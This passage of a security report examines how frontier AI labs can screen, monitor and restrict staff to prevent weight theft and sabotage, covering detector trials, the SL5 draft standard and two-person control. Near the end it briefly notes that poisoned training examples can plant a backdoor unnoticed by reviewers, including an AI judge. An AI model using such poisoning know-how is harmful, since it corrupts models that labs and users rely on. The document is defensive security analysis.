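The DARPA trial avoided some of these problems by using the logs of about 5,500 real people at an unnamed company, with their identities hidden from the researchers. A separate team led by CERT invented insider plots and added matching events to the logs of suitable employees. In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues describe how they worked from fictional narratives. The planted activity appeared in about 0.2 per cent of users and 0.08 per cent of user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day).

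Senator and colleagues reported that their detector, at best, ranked a planted user-day above a normal one almost 98 per cent of the time (a score of 0.979, where guessing would score 0.5). But a month contained roughly 150,000 user-days, so the 2 per cent or so of normal ones that ranked above a typical planted one would number in the thousands. The table compares this detector with one designed for a particular plot, in which an ambitious employee recruits others to steal files and start a rival company.

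| User-days an analyst reads, from the top | Planted days found by the general detector (accuracy 0.979, 44 planted) | Planted days found by the detector for one plot (accuracy 0.806, 98 planted) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 2 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 46 |
| 5,000 | 37 | 48 |

The detector with the better accuracy score would have been less useful to an analyst with time to read 500 user-days. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different months, but the usual measure of accuracy can't show how good the top of the list is. Even so, 2 correct leads in 50 is far better than the roughly 0.015 expected by chance. An analyst also doesn't need to find every planted day, because one good lead can expose the rest of a plot.

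The detector designed for one plot did well partly because its designers had guessed the right plot. In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, Goldberg, Young and colleagues (2017) extended the trial to 16 months and 54 planted cases, covering 28 plots. The best detector changed from month to month, and nobody could have known in advance which to trust. Combining many detectors gave a monthly accuracy between 0.75 and 0.93, usually close to that of the month's best detector. The combination also beat most of the detectors designed for particular plots.

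Even this trial could not measure the true rate of false alarms. The researchers treated all the real employees as innocent, so if one of them was stealing files, a correct flag would have counted as a mistake. The planted cases were also only as realistic as the experts' ideas about how insiders behave. On the computers of the time, loading a month of logs took up to ten days and scoring them took another seven, so a thief could have copied a model and resigned before the list was ready.

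### How many alerts a lab would get

Google has used a detector called Facade since 2018. It compares information about an employee, such as their team and meetings, with who normally opens a given document or database. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues trained it without examples of real attacks, by pairing employees with files they had no reason to open (*Facade*, 2024). If several people with similar jobs open similar files at about the same time, Facade discards the alert, because they probably share a work reason.

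Kantchelian and colleagues report that Facade wrongly flags fewer than 0.01 per cent of users a day, while published detectors often have false-alarm rates of 1 per cent or more. For 400 people, a rate of 1 per cent would mean four false alarms a day, or about 1,000 in a working year. A rate of 0.01 per cent would mean about ten a year. A lab could investigate ten alerts properly, but with 1,000 its analysts would probably start closing them unread.

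A setting strict enough to keep the rate this low also misses more attackers. Kantchelian and colleagues tested Facade with simulated attacks, and they report that it also found several real malicious events within weeks of its introduction. But Google was already using Facade during the year in which Linwei Ding uploaded files undetected. Facade may have missed him because it looks for access that doesn't fit a person's job, and Ding worked on the kind of systems that many of his files described. A lab may struggle to match Facade's error rate, because Google trained it on the activity of more than 100,000 people.

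### Language models as analysts

Language models can read messages, tickets and logs together, which older detectors do badly, but the results vary greatly with the language model used. When Li and colleagues gave six models the same instructions, the share of normal entries wrongly flagged ranged from 2 to 64 per cent. A lab that changed its detector's model would therefore need to test the detector again.

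A model can also detect an attack but flag the wrong person. In *OrgForge-IT*, an insider phones a colleague called Chris, and someone then logs in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models connected the call with the login, but eight classified Chris as suspicious, although he was the victim and his normal work had continued on his usual devices. The other two, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, cleared him. These were early-2026 models, and newer ones may do better, but an analyst should always ask whether an account's owner was the person using it.

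Li and colleagues estimate that their system cut the number of logs staff had to review at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu by about 90 per cent. This figure doesn't measure how many insiders the system caught or missed. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) reviewed such tools for nuclear sites and concluded that known insider cases are too few to test the tools well, and that people should make the decisions. They also warn that people tend to trust an AI system's output even when it is wrong, which makes human review a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

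### Researchers without a normal working day

Detectors work best when people do roughly the same thing every day, which many AI researchers don't. Someone may work past midnight before a deadline, move terabytes of files when a training run ends, then join a new project and open hundreds of unfamiliar documents. Alghamdi and colleagues' list of warning signs includes work outside normal hours, bursts of activity, heavy file access and actions that don't match a person's role, and an honest researcher could show all four in a week.

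Monitoring usually compares a researcher's activity with their own history or with their team's activity. A researcher's history is no longer a guide when the project changes, and a team of five is too small to establish what is normal for its members. Months of extra history help only if the new work resembles the old.

The closest published evidence on irregular technical work comes from *ADR* (2026), which describes a system that monitors the AI agents a company's staff use, rather than the staff. Human analysts judged 49 per cent of the system's alerts to be false, largely because of complicated but harmless sessions such as analysing a large codebase. Another 17 per cent correctly detected suspicious activity that turned out to be harmless, mostly from the company's own security testers. Many people at a lab analyse large codebases or test security.

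A narrow rule avoids much of the difficulty. If nobody's job involves sending a complete set of weights outside the lab's servers, software can flag or block that action without a model of normal behaviour. Kantchelian and colleagues note that such rules are very accurate for behaviour that security staff have anticipated, but staff can't anticipate everything, so Google also uses Facade.

### Colleagues and managers as detectors

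Co-workers can notice things that are hard to find in logs, such as a grudge or an inconsistent story. Other people had noticed worrying behaviour in 39 per cent of the cases Jaros and colleagues studied, and the Secret Service and CERT found that most saboteurs had shown worrying behaviour at work before they acted. Neither finding shows how often co-workers worry about someone harmless.

An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose that in a year colleagues would report 40 per cent of harmful insiders and 2 per cent of harmless staff. Among 400 people with 2 harmful insiders, the lab would receive about nine reports, of which an average of 0.8, or about 9 per cent, would be correct. The lab could manage that many reports, but the figures depend on colleagues reporting harmless staff as rarely as assumed here.

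Supervisors and coworkers often don't report their concerns about a colleague. Wood and Marshall-Mies examined why in *Improving Supervisor and Co-Worker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (2003), a PERSEREC study based on interviews and focus groups. Participants said they would report a colleague who seemed to be spying. They were much less willing to report drinking or debts, because they saw no clear connection with security and didn't want to damage someone's career over a private problem. Their reluctance was partly sensible, since debt is a weak predictor of misconduct. Asking staff to report specific acts, such as using someone else's login, should produce fewer but better reports.

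Fear of an overreaction is another reason for silence, as it was in Jack Teixeira's unit. People may also fear for themselves. *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) reports a 2010 survey of federal employees by the US Merit Systems Protection Board. Among those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report of wrongdoing, about a third said they had suffered reprisals or been threatened with them. The survey covered waste and lawbreaking of all kinds, and employees may misjudge why a manager treated them badly. But a colleague deciding whether to speak up will also act on what they believe about reprisals, whether or not they are right.

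An employer can reduce both fears by responding mildly to a report at first, as the Energy Department's reliability programme does, and by telling the person who made the report what happened as a result. Managers and staff also need a way to report outside their own team, since a manager may hesitate to admit trouble there and staff may want to report the manager.

### Whether monitoring deters or provokes

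The best field evidence that monitoring reduces theft comes from restaurants. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 restaurants whose owners had installed software that searched sales records for signs of theft, such as a waiter cancelling a bill after the customer had paid cash. The restaurants adopted the software at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet have it. Detectable theft fell by about a fifth and sales rose by about 7 per cent. Most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently rather than from thieves leaving.

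Waiters who stopped stealing could earn more by selling more and collecting larger tips, but an engineer offered millions for a set of weights has no such alternative. Restaurant theft is also frequent and small, so a waiter soon learns that the software works. The study measured only theft that the software could recognise, and some staff may have switched to other methods. The study still shows that monitoring aimed at a specific kind of theft can work without driving staff away or making them less productive.

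Monitoring can also make people behave worse. In *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those under surveillance were more likely to ignore instructions, damage property and steal from work. The survey alone can't show that monitoring caused this, because employers may monitor most where staff already misbehave. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with about 200 other employees. They told half that they would be monitored during a set of tasks, and that half cheated more. The researchers suggest that people who feel watched rely on the watcher to police their conduct and feel less responsible for it themselves. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly.

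Cheating on a short task is very different from stealing a model, and an experiment that lasts minutes can't show how people behave after a year of monitoring. Larger reviews suggest that the average effects of monitoring are small. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and slightly more stress among monitored workers. Workers' attitudes were better where employers were open about the monitoring and made it less intrusive. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found a correlation of only about 0.09 between monitoring and misconduct. Most of this research covers employers measuring how well people work, which staff may resent more than a log of who opened the weights.

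Even a small backlash could matter to a lab, because so few of its staff are harmful insiders to begin with. If 2 of 400 employees are harmful and monitoring stops a third of such insiders, 1.3 get through on average. If resentment of the monitoring turns one more employee against the lab, 2 of the 3 get through on average, the same number as with no monitoring. No study is large enough to rule out an effect of that size. This risk is a reason to keep monitoring narrow, explain it to staff, and avoid measures such as recording every keystroke, which would annoy staff and add little to a log of access to the weights.

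### Support from the employer

Carnegie Mellon researchers have argued that employers rely too much on restrictions and should also give staff reasons not to want to do harm. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore and colleagues, 2016) focuses on perceived organisational support, meaning how far employees believe their employer values their work and cares about their wellbeing. In a small survey of organisations, those with more support reported less insider misconduct. The direction of cause is unclear, since an employer that has just suffered a theft may become less supportive of its staff. Well-run organisations may also be better at both supporting staff and preventing misconduct.

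An older field experiment gives firmer evidence that how employers treat staff affects theft. Jerald Greenberg's *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990) compared three factories owned by a company that had to cut pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of them. Managers at one explained the reasons at length and expressed regret, while those at the other made only a brief announcement. Theft rose at both, but much more at the second, and changed little at the third factory, which had no pay cut. With one factory in each group, local differences could explain some of the gap. But the result fits the sabotage cases, in which a bad event at work was usually the trigger, and a careful explanation takes little effort.

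A lab could treat staff better when it cancels a project, refuses a promotion or dismisses someone. This would probably help most against sabotage and leaks by aggrieved staff. It would help less against an engineer who wants to start a company with the lab's technology, and hardly at all against an infiltrator like Ana Montes.

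## What frontier labs do now and what published standards ask

Frontier labs publish little about how they screen and monitor their staff. Their safety frameworks mainly specify which attackers a dangerous model must be secure against, and their job ads describe the investigators they want to hire. The fullest account of what a lab should do comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security staff from several labs.

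### What the labs have said themselves

Leading labs made commitments in 2025 that differ in how much protection they promise against insiders. Anthropic said in May 2025 that more than 100 security controls protected its most capable model, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. But its policy did not require these protections to stop "sophisticated insiders", which broadly meant staff with lasting access to the systems that process the weights, the people best placed to steal them.

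Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used RAND's Security Levels. It recommended the second level for models that could seriously help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the third or fourth for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Only the third level and above are meant to withstand insiders, so the framework allowed models in the first group to have security that an employee might defeat.

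Meta's framework limited access to a small number of experts if a model reached the highest risk threshold. xAI wrote that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. That claim does not cover an employee working for a state. OpenAI listed access controls, monitoring and an insider-risk programme in a system card that July, but did not explain how the programme worked. None of these commitments specifies what checks a person must pass before getting access to weights. Labs revise such documents often, so the details may have changed.

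Their more recent statements are no more specific. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It did not say whom it vets, how often, or how many people fail. In its securities filing, Anthropic warns that applicants may use false identities and that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. OpenAI told the newspaper that it treats protecting its technology and people "as a matter of national importance", a statement that does not describe its methods.

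OpenAI's job advertisement *Insider Risk Investigator* asked for at least five years' experience and practical knowledge of software that gathers security logs in one place and software that looks for unusual user behaviour. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes a newer and more senior post at OpenAI. It requires eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and pays a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. The investigator would look for threats before anyone reports them, using logs, access records and interviews, and would also check suppliers.

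Anthropic has advertised separate jobs for outside and inside threats. A threat-intelligence engineer tracks hacking groups that target AI labs. According to Huxiu, an internal risk investigator handles alerts about staff, conducts "sensitive interviews" and looks into whether outsiders are targeting employees. It makes sense for one investigator to do both, because an engineer who copies files after a recruiter's approach may look, from the logs alone, like someone working to a deadline.

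These advertisements show that OpenAI and Anthropic use, or plan to use, the kind of detection software whose tests were unrealistic. They don't show how many false alarms the software raises at a lab or what happens to the people it flags.

### What the press has reported

Most of what is known about the labs' physical precautions comes from the *Financial Times* article that Constantin summarises. It reported on 24 November 2026 that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. At Meta, the Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs. For each company, the newspaper relied on a person familiar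 with that company's plans.

Closing off an office limits what each employee can see and overhear, even if the lab has misjudged that employee. It helps only if the lab enforces the boundary. Prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer hid a recorder in a conference room that only executives and their assistants could book. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

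Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also warned their staff about recruiters this year, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. Their advice ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. An engineer in Google's AI division told the *Times* that a woman had approached him at a gym in New York, claimed to come from a town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy.

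The approach probably left little trace in Google's logs, but the engineer could report it at almost no risk to himself because he hadn't yet done anything wrong. A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected incidents of this kind had nearly doubled in a year. Some of the increase may come from the warnings, since staff who have heard about such approaches are more likely to report them.

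Security teams may have less influence over senior people. Huxiu quotes a recruiter of security staff who said these teams have no veto and executives do whatever they want. A former head of security at the chip-equipment maker ASML said 90 per cent of companies ignore the risk of someone infiltrating their leadership. That figure is only an impression, but the concern is reasonable. An investigator can easily question an engineer about an unreported foreign contact, but would find it much harder to question the chief executive who sets the investigator's budget.

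### The growth in counterintelligence hiring

News reports on the labs' recruitment of former spies rely on workforce data from Revelio Labs that Reuters compiled and other outlets repeated. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI's figure rose from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

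It is not entirely clear whether Revelio counted hires or job advertisements. Ma writes that the companies hired these people, while Huxiu uses a Chinese word that can mean either hiring staff or advertising for them. The two counts can differ because an advertised job can stay vacant for months, and one advertisement can fill several jobs. "Counterintelligence" could also include people like Anthropic's threat-intelligence engineer, who mainly looks for outside hackers. The figures therefore don't show how many people investigate insiders.

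The hiring figures also leave out departures. The Information's *AI Startups Continue to Masquerade as SaaS Businesses* reported in its headline that OpenAI had laid off some "insider risk" employees. A lab that replaces a dismissed team will record a burst of hiring without having a larger team. Even so, both companies' figures more than doubled in less than a year, which suggests that the companies now take espionage more seriously, though the increase gives little indication of whether the new staff are catching anyone.

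### RAND's five Security Levels

RAND's levels give labs a common way to say how secure they are. RAND defines each level by the strongest kind of attacker a lab should be able to withstand, and describes the attackers by their rough size, time and budget. The last column of the table shows what each kind of attacker implies for a lab's staff.

| Level | Attacker | Scale of one operation | What it implies for staff |
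|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | The attacker is an outsider, so screening adds little |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Careless staff matter more than disloyal ones |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | The lab needs an insider threat programme and few people with access |
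| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | An intelligence service may bribe or threaten an employee |
| SL5 | The strongest states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | The lab must assume that a trusted employee could be an agent |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for screening, and the security reviews reported in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. A strong insider programme alone would not take a lab to SL3, because RAND's levels cover the whole organisation. Many of the 38 ways to attack a lab that RAND identified need no help from staff.

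An attacker with a billion dollars and several years can probably find someone who will pass a lab's vetting. At SL5, a lab therefore also needs systems that one disloyal person can't defeat.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 to work out how labs could reach Security Level 5 (SL5). It wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to the task force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 if current trends continue.

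*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, version 0.1, published in March 2026, and no lab has to follow it. It adds requirements to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute, and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Its acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not mean that they endorse the draft.

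The draft would put research on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit inside it in "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and signed code can run. A physical limit on the enclave's connection speed would slow down anyone copying the weights out, whatever their clearance. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact speed open. If it were one megabyte per second, copying out a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days.

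A lab would then assign every job to one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights, and review these assignments at least once a year. The Task Force keeps the detailed definitions, decision criteria and thresholds for acting on monitoring in a separate document, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework* (2025). The table shows what the draft standard itself requires.

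| Tier | Checks | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private questionnaire; at SenL-1, again every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Private questionnaire | Closer than at SenL-2 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and referees | Closer than at SenL-3 | Also give notice of travel and accept two-person rules |
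| SenL-5 | As SenL-4, again every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Also follow custodians' procedures and accept limits after leaving |

The obligations to report outside jobs and contacts have the clearest connection to known cases, such as that of Linwei Ding, who had a company in China. Ding might have lied about it, but a false declaration would have given Google an easy reason to act once it learned of his pitch to investors.

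Everyone fills in the questionnaire, which Thiergart and colleagues call a "Private SF-86" after the government form. Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees, 400 of whom can reach the weights. Repeating the questionnaire every 18 months would produce about 2,700 reviews a year. If the reviews wrongly flagged a tenth of harmless people, as in the earlier example, about 270 innocent employees would come under suspicion each year, most of them with no access to the weights. A shorter form for the lower tiers would avoid many of these flags, but the lab would then have to do more checking when someone moved to a more sensitive job.

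Collecting so many questionnaires also creates a new target for theft. A recruiter could use honest answers about debts, relatives abroad and past drug use to decide whom to approach and how. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records on about 21.5 million people. Labs' personnel systems are vulnerable too. Huxiu reports that Cathedral, a security company taking part in Anthropic's testing programme, attacked the outside software that Anthropic uses for personnel and other office work. Cathedral's AI agent reached meeting notes, salaries and job offers in less than 12 hours. Anthropic said that the test affected a limited number of systems and did not reach weights or code.

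Staff at the top tier are rescreened only slightly more often than staff at the bottom. After an arrest or a bankruptcy, the next scheduled review is on average nine months away at SenL-1 and six and a half months at SenL-5. Both waits are far shorter than under the old government system, but still much too long to stop someone who copies files within days of deciding to. The draft also calls for rescreening when monitoring raises a concern or someone moves to a higher tier, so the system depends heavily on how good the monitoring is.

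### Two people at all times

At the highest tier, the draft requires two-person control, so operations on the weights need two authorised people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. The lab can enforce this with cryptography by giving each person only part of what is needed to unlock the files. Secure areas, called Red Zones, must have two authorised people present at all times. Anyone below SenL-5, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers, must have a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the lab must log what they do.

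Thiergart and colleagues justify the rule partly by the limits of private vetting against sophisticated attackers. If 2 of 400 people are harmful and the lab pairs people at random, the chance that both members of a pair are harmful is about 1 in 80,000, compared with 1 in 200 for one person. The real benefit will be smaller, because a harmful employee may choose a trusting partner, and a busy partner may approve requests without reading them. NIST suggests rotating people through these duties, which makes it harder for a pair to plan something together.

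The rule for Red Zones may be impractical as written. Any system with network access to the protected models and secrets must be in a Red Zone, so researchers who use the secure network would spend their working days there. Each would need either SenL-5 clearance or a constant escort. A lab with 300 such researchers would have to hire a large staff of escorts or make SenL-5, the tier meant for a few custodians, the normal tier for research. In a later version of the screening requirement, the SL5 Task Force refers instead to people with unescorted access to the Weight Enclaves, which would be a much smaller group.

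### Whether private vetting is enough

Thiergart and colleagues call their tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they consider private vetting "inherently limited" and doubt that it is strong enough. The first open question in their draft is whether SL5 requires government involvement, which could mean classified contracts, sharing information with agencies or new legal powers. They also leave open how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard and how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

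A private questionnaire is weaker than the government's in at least two ways. Lying on the government form is a crime, while a lab can usually do little more than dismiss someone who lies on its questionnaire. A lab can also check answers only against records that a private company may lawfully obtain, so it can't ask an intelligence agency whether a referee works for a foreign service.

In its later text, the SL5 Task Force says that a government partnership would give the strongest assurance. Such a partnership would give labs more information, but Ames, Montes and Teixeira all held government clearances, and agencies have not shown how well their clearance decisions predict harm. A lab with access to government vetting would still need the two-person rule and the limit on copying speed.

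### Evidence behind the requirements

The draft standard cites no study of whether vetting predicts harm. Its 30 references are mostly technical specifications, government directives and papers on computer security. It also does not explain why the rescreening interval is 13 months or state how many harmful people the SenL-4 interviews should catch. RAND's levels rest largely on expert judgement about what attackers can do, and the labs' statements quoted above include no screening results.

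The draft reproduces a NIST passage that comes closest to such evidence. The passage refers to "compelling evidence" that workplace behaviour such as continuing disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often precedes some types of insider crime, but gives no source. The claim fits the sabotage cases that the Secret Service and CERT collected, but those had no comparison group. NIST uses the claim to support using personnel records to decide whom to monitor more closely, and warns that this could raise significant privacy concerns.

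## Which practices labs could adopt for each kind of access

A lab can borrow the SL5 draft's main idea, stricter checks for more dangerous access, without sending everyone a long questionnaire. Take an imaginary lab with 4,000 employees, 400 of whom can copy the weights of its best model. Suppose it reorganises their access and ends up with four groups:

- Model users, about 3,500 people, can only send prompts to internal models.
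- Researchers, about 380, run code on the weights inside a closed cluster but can't copy them out.
- Custodians, 20 people, can move the raw files.
- Training and safeguards staff, about 300, can change the training data, the training code or the controls that prevent misuse. About 200 of them are also researchers, and both sets of rules apply to them.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes similar tiers of screening for foreign employees of US labs. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists. Staff who query unreleased models or test them for weapons-related abilities would face a review of their foreign contacts. The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny.

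The harm that someone's access makes possible doesn't depend on nationality, so the imaginary lab grades everyone this way. But it reviews the contacts only of people who run the weapons-related tests. If it reviewed everyone who queries an unreleased model and wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless people, as in the earlier example, about 350 innocent users would come under suspicion. The lab logs everyone's queries and the models' answers, which Just Security also recommends.

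### Why 20 people are safer than 400

Suppose again that each person has a 1 in 200 chance of being harmful, and that a screen catches 80 per cent of harmful people and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. Suppose also that investigators reach the right answer about everyone it flags, which is optimistic. The table gives the chance that the harmful people who keep their access are enough to steal the weights.

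| People who can move raw weights | Screened | People a transfer requires | Average false flags | Chance that a theft is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | No | 1 | 0 | 87% |
| 400 | Yes | 1 | 40 | 33% |
| 20 | No | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 20 | Yes | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 20 | No | 2 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 20 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 0.02% |

Cutting the number of people with access from 400 to 20 lowers the risk more than screening all 400, even if none of the 20 are screened. If the lab also screens the 20, its security team can investigate the two people flagged thoroughly and fairly, which it probably couldn't do for the forty flagged among 400. Only about 4 per cent of flags are right in either case, because the share of harmful people stays the same.

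An intelligence service would concentrate on the 20 custodians. If that made each of them three times as likely to be harmful, the chance of a possible theft from an unscreened group would be 26 per cent instead of 10. Each would have to be about 19 times as likely to be harmful before the chance was as high as it was before the lab restricted access. The 380 people who lost raw access still include almost two harmful people on average, who could tamper with code or leave with know-how.

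A two-person rule is useful because it works without anyone knowing which custodian is disloyal. Suppose screening catches only 20 per cent of harmful people instead of 80 because outside recruiters have learned to beat it. If one custodian can move the weights alone, the chance that a theft is possible rises from 2 to about 8 per cent. If a transfer requires two custodians, the chance rises from 0.02 to 0.3 per cent. These figures assume that whether one custodian is harmful is independent of whether the others are, and that an honest custodian never helps by mistake. The risk under a two-person rule would be higher than these figures if an intelligence service recruited two custodians, or if one custodian borrowed a colleague's login.

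The rule also fails if one engineer can switch it off. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends that no one acting alone be able to copy or alter the weights by any route, including those that staff use. It also proposes that US agencies carry out test attacks on strategically important AI systems every quarter, sometimes starting with an insider's login. Such an exercise would directly test whether one custodian can get the files out, and a lab could have the result within weeks. Screening has no such direct test, so a lab might wait decades to learn whether its interviews work.

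### What each practice offers

The evidence column in the next table is based on the studies and cases described earlier. The costs and delays are rough estimates for a private lab.

| Practice | Evidence | Cost and delay | First response to a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check in person | Good against impostors, irrelevant to other insiders | Low; about a day | Hold the job offer until the applicant explains |
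| Record checks | Fair for misconduct in similar jobs; weak for debts and old convictions | Low; one to three weeks | Ask the person, then verify the answer |
| Interviews with the person and referees | Weak for espionage | Moderate; two to four weeks | Check the doubtful answer against another source |
| Continuous vetting | Finds recorded events sooner; little evidence that it prevents harm | Moderate; no delay | Confirm that the record belongs to the right person, then talk to them |
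| Monitoring | Good for narrow rules; mostly simulations for "unusual" behaviour | Low for narrow rules, high for broad systems; no delay | Search the person's earlier logs, and pause raw access if doubt remains |
| Two-person control | Few direct tests, but it needs no prediction about individuals | High in staff time; minutes to hours per action | Stop the action and ask a third person to review it |

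### Model users and researchers

For model users, the lab checks identity in person and confirms degrees and past jobs. These checks can run while the applicant works out a notice period, so they rarely delay a start date. Interviews about loyalty, continuous vetting and two-person control would be expensive for 3,500 people who never handle the weight files. If the logs show someone asking a model for help with a weapon, an analyst should read the whole session before speaking to that person, who may be testing the model.

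Researchers get the same checks, plus a search for recent convictions for fraud, theft or hacking and for lawsuits over stolen code. They also declare outside jobs and business interests once a year, and the lab compares a sample of the declarations with company registers, a step that might have exposed Linwei Ding's start-up. The main protection is the closed cluster, which blocks attempts to send out a full set of weights and alerts the security team. The team should search the researcher's earlier transfers the same day, although a single blocked transfer is more likely to come from a badly written script than from an attempted theft.

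Whether to interview every researcher depends on how much the cluster reduces the loss a harmful insider could cause. In the earlier example, that loss was $100 million, and a $5,000 interview averted an average of $50,000 in losses per employee. If the cluster cuts the loss to $5 million for a researcher, the same interview averts only $2,500 and isn't worth holding. The interview breaks even at a loss of $10 million, so a lab that thinks one researcher could carry away know-how worth more than that should interview them all.

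### Custodians

The lab applies every practice in the table to custodians. It interviews them and several former colleagues, asks about finances and foreign contacts, and repeats the record checks automatically. The evidence for most of these practices is weak, but with only 20 custodians, the lab can afford even weak checks. Delays also matter less, because a new custodian can work as a researcher until the checks are complete.

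Twenty custodians are enough for a two-person rule. Keeping two on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time people, and the rest can cover holidays, illness and suspensions. Starting a transfer should always require two custodians, but any one custodian should be able to stop it. The lab should assign the pairs by rota, so that a disloyal custodian can't pick an inattentive partner.

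After a serious flag, a lab should suspend the custodian's raw access within the hour while investigators check the facts. The custodian should stay on full pay, with no entry in their personnel file. The investigators should have a deadline, perhaps two weeks, because a suspension that lasts for months becomes a punishment.

### Training and safeguards staff

Two-person review is less useful against sabotage than against theft. A custodian who sees an unexpected request to copy the weights knows that something is wrong, but a reviewer who reads a thousand training examples may not notice that a few hundred of them plant a backdoor, just as the AI judge in the Phantom Transfer experiment did not. Review will catch a crude change to training code and make it harder to deny responsibility, but the lab shouldn't assume that reviewed data is clean.

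The lab records who added each piece of data or code, uses software to sign each approved version, and keeps old versions so that it can retrain from a point before a suspect change. Storage and occasional repeat training runs make this expensive. Nobody can switch off a safeguard alone, and any exception expires after a day unless two people from different teams renew it. This category also includes staff who run the logs and the approval system, since they could hide a theft by someone else.

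This group should go through the same record checks before access as researchers. Managers may do more good than a background check, because sabotage often follows a dispute at work. When someone in this group loses a promotion or receives notice, the lab can ask a colleague to approve their changes for a while. If a change is flagged, the lab should first freeze it, and the person can carry on with other work while someone finds out what the change does.

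### Executives, contractors and data-centre staff

Executives should be grouped with the safeguards staff, even though most are formally model users, because a chief executive who can order an exception has as much power as someone who can disable a safeguard. No executive needs raw access. Any exception an executive requests should require a custodian's consent and notice to a board member. Executives should also declare their foreign contacts and outside interests to the board.

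A reported case at the chip maker Nvidia suggests that such rules matter in practice. Ma reports that Nvidia's chief executive lost his post in November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials believed to be working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board doesn't think the company lost any secrets, and China denies espionage. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told *Fortune* that by the time security staff raise a concern, an executive may be too emotionally involved to listen. He recommended giving other people a way to intervene. At a lab, the head of security could be allowed to go straight to the board.

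A lab should place contractors in the same group as employees with the same access. It should inspect the contractors' identity documents itself, because an impostor who fooled the company supplying the contractors would otherwise get in on that company's assurance.

Data-centre technicians may have no login but can physically reach the machines. If the lab encrypts the disks and keeps the keys elsewhere, a technician who removes a disk cannot read it, and the checks used for researchers are enough. If technicians can reach unencrypted weights, they count as custodians and should work in pairs. Many technicians will work for a cloud company, so the lab needs a contract that lets it audit these measures. Guards should also check equipment leaving the building, which does not require them to judge anyone's character.

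### What a company can't do alone

A lab can't search intelligence records or read classified reports about who is approaching AI researchers. It may also never learn that a rival has just dismissed an applicant for stealing files, because labs, unlike nuclear operators, have no system for sharing such information. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes a July bill meant to help AI companies work together against espionage.

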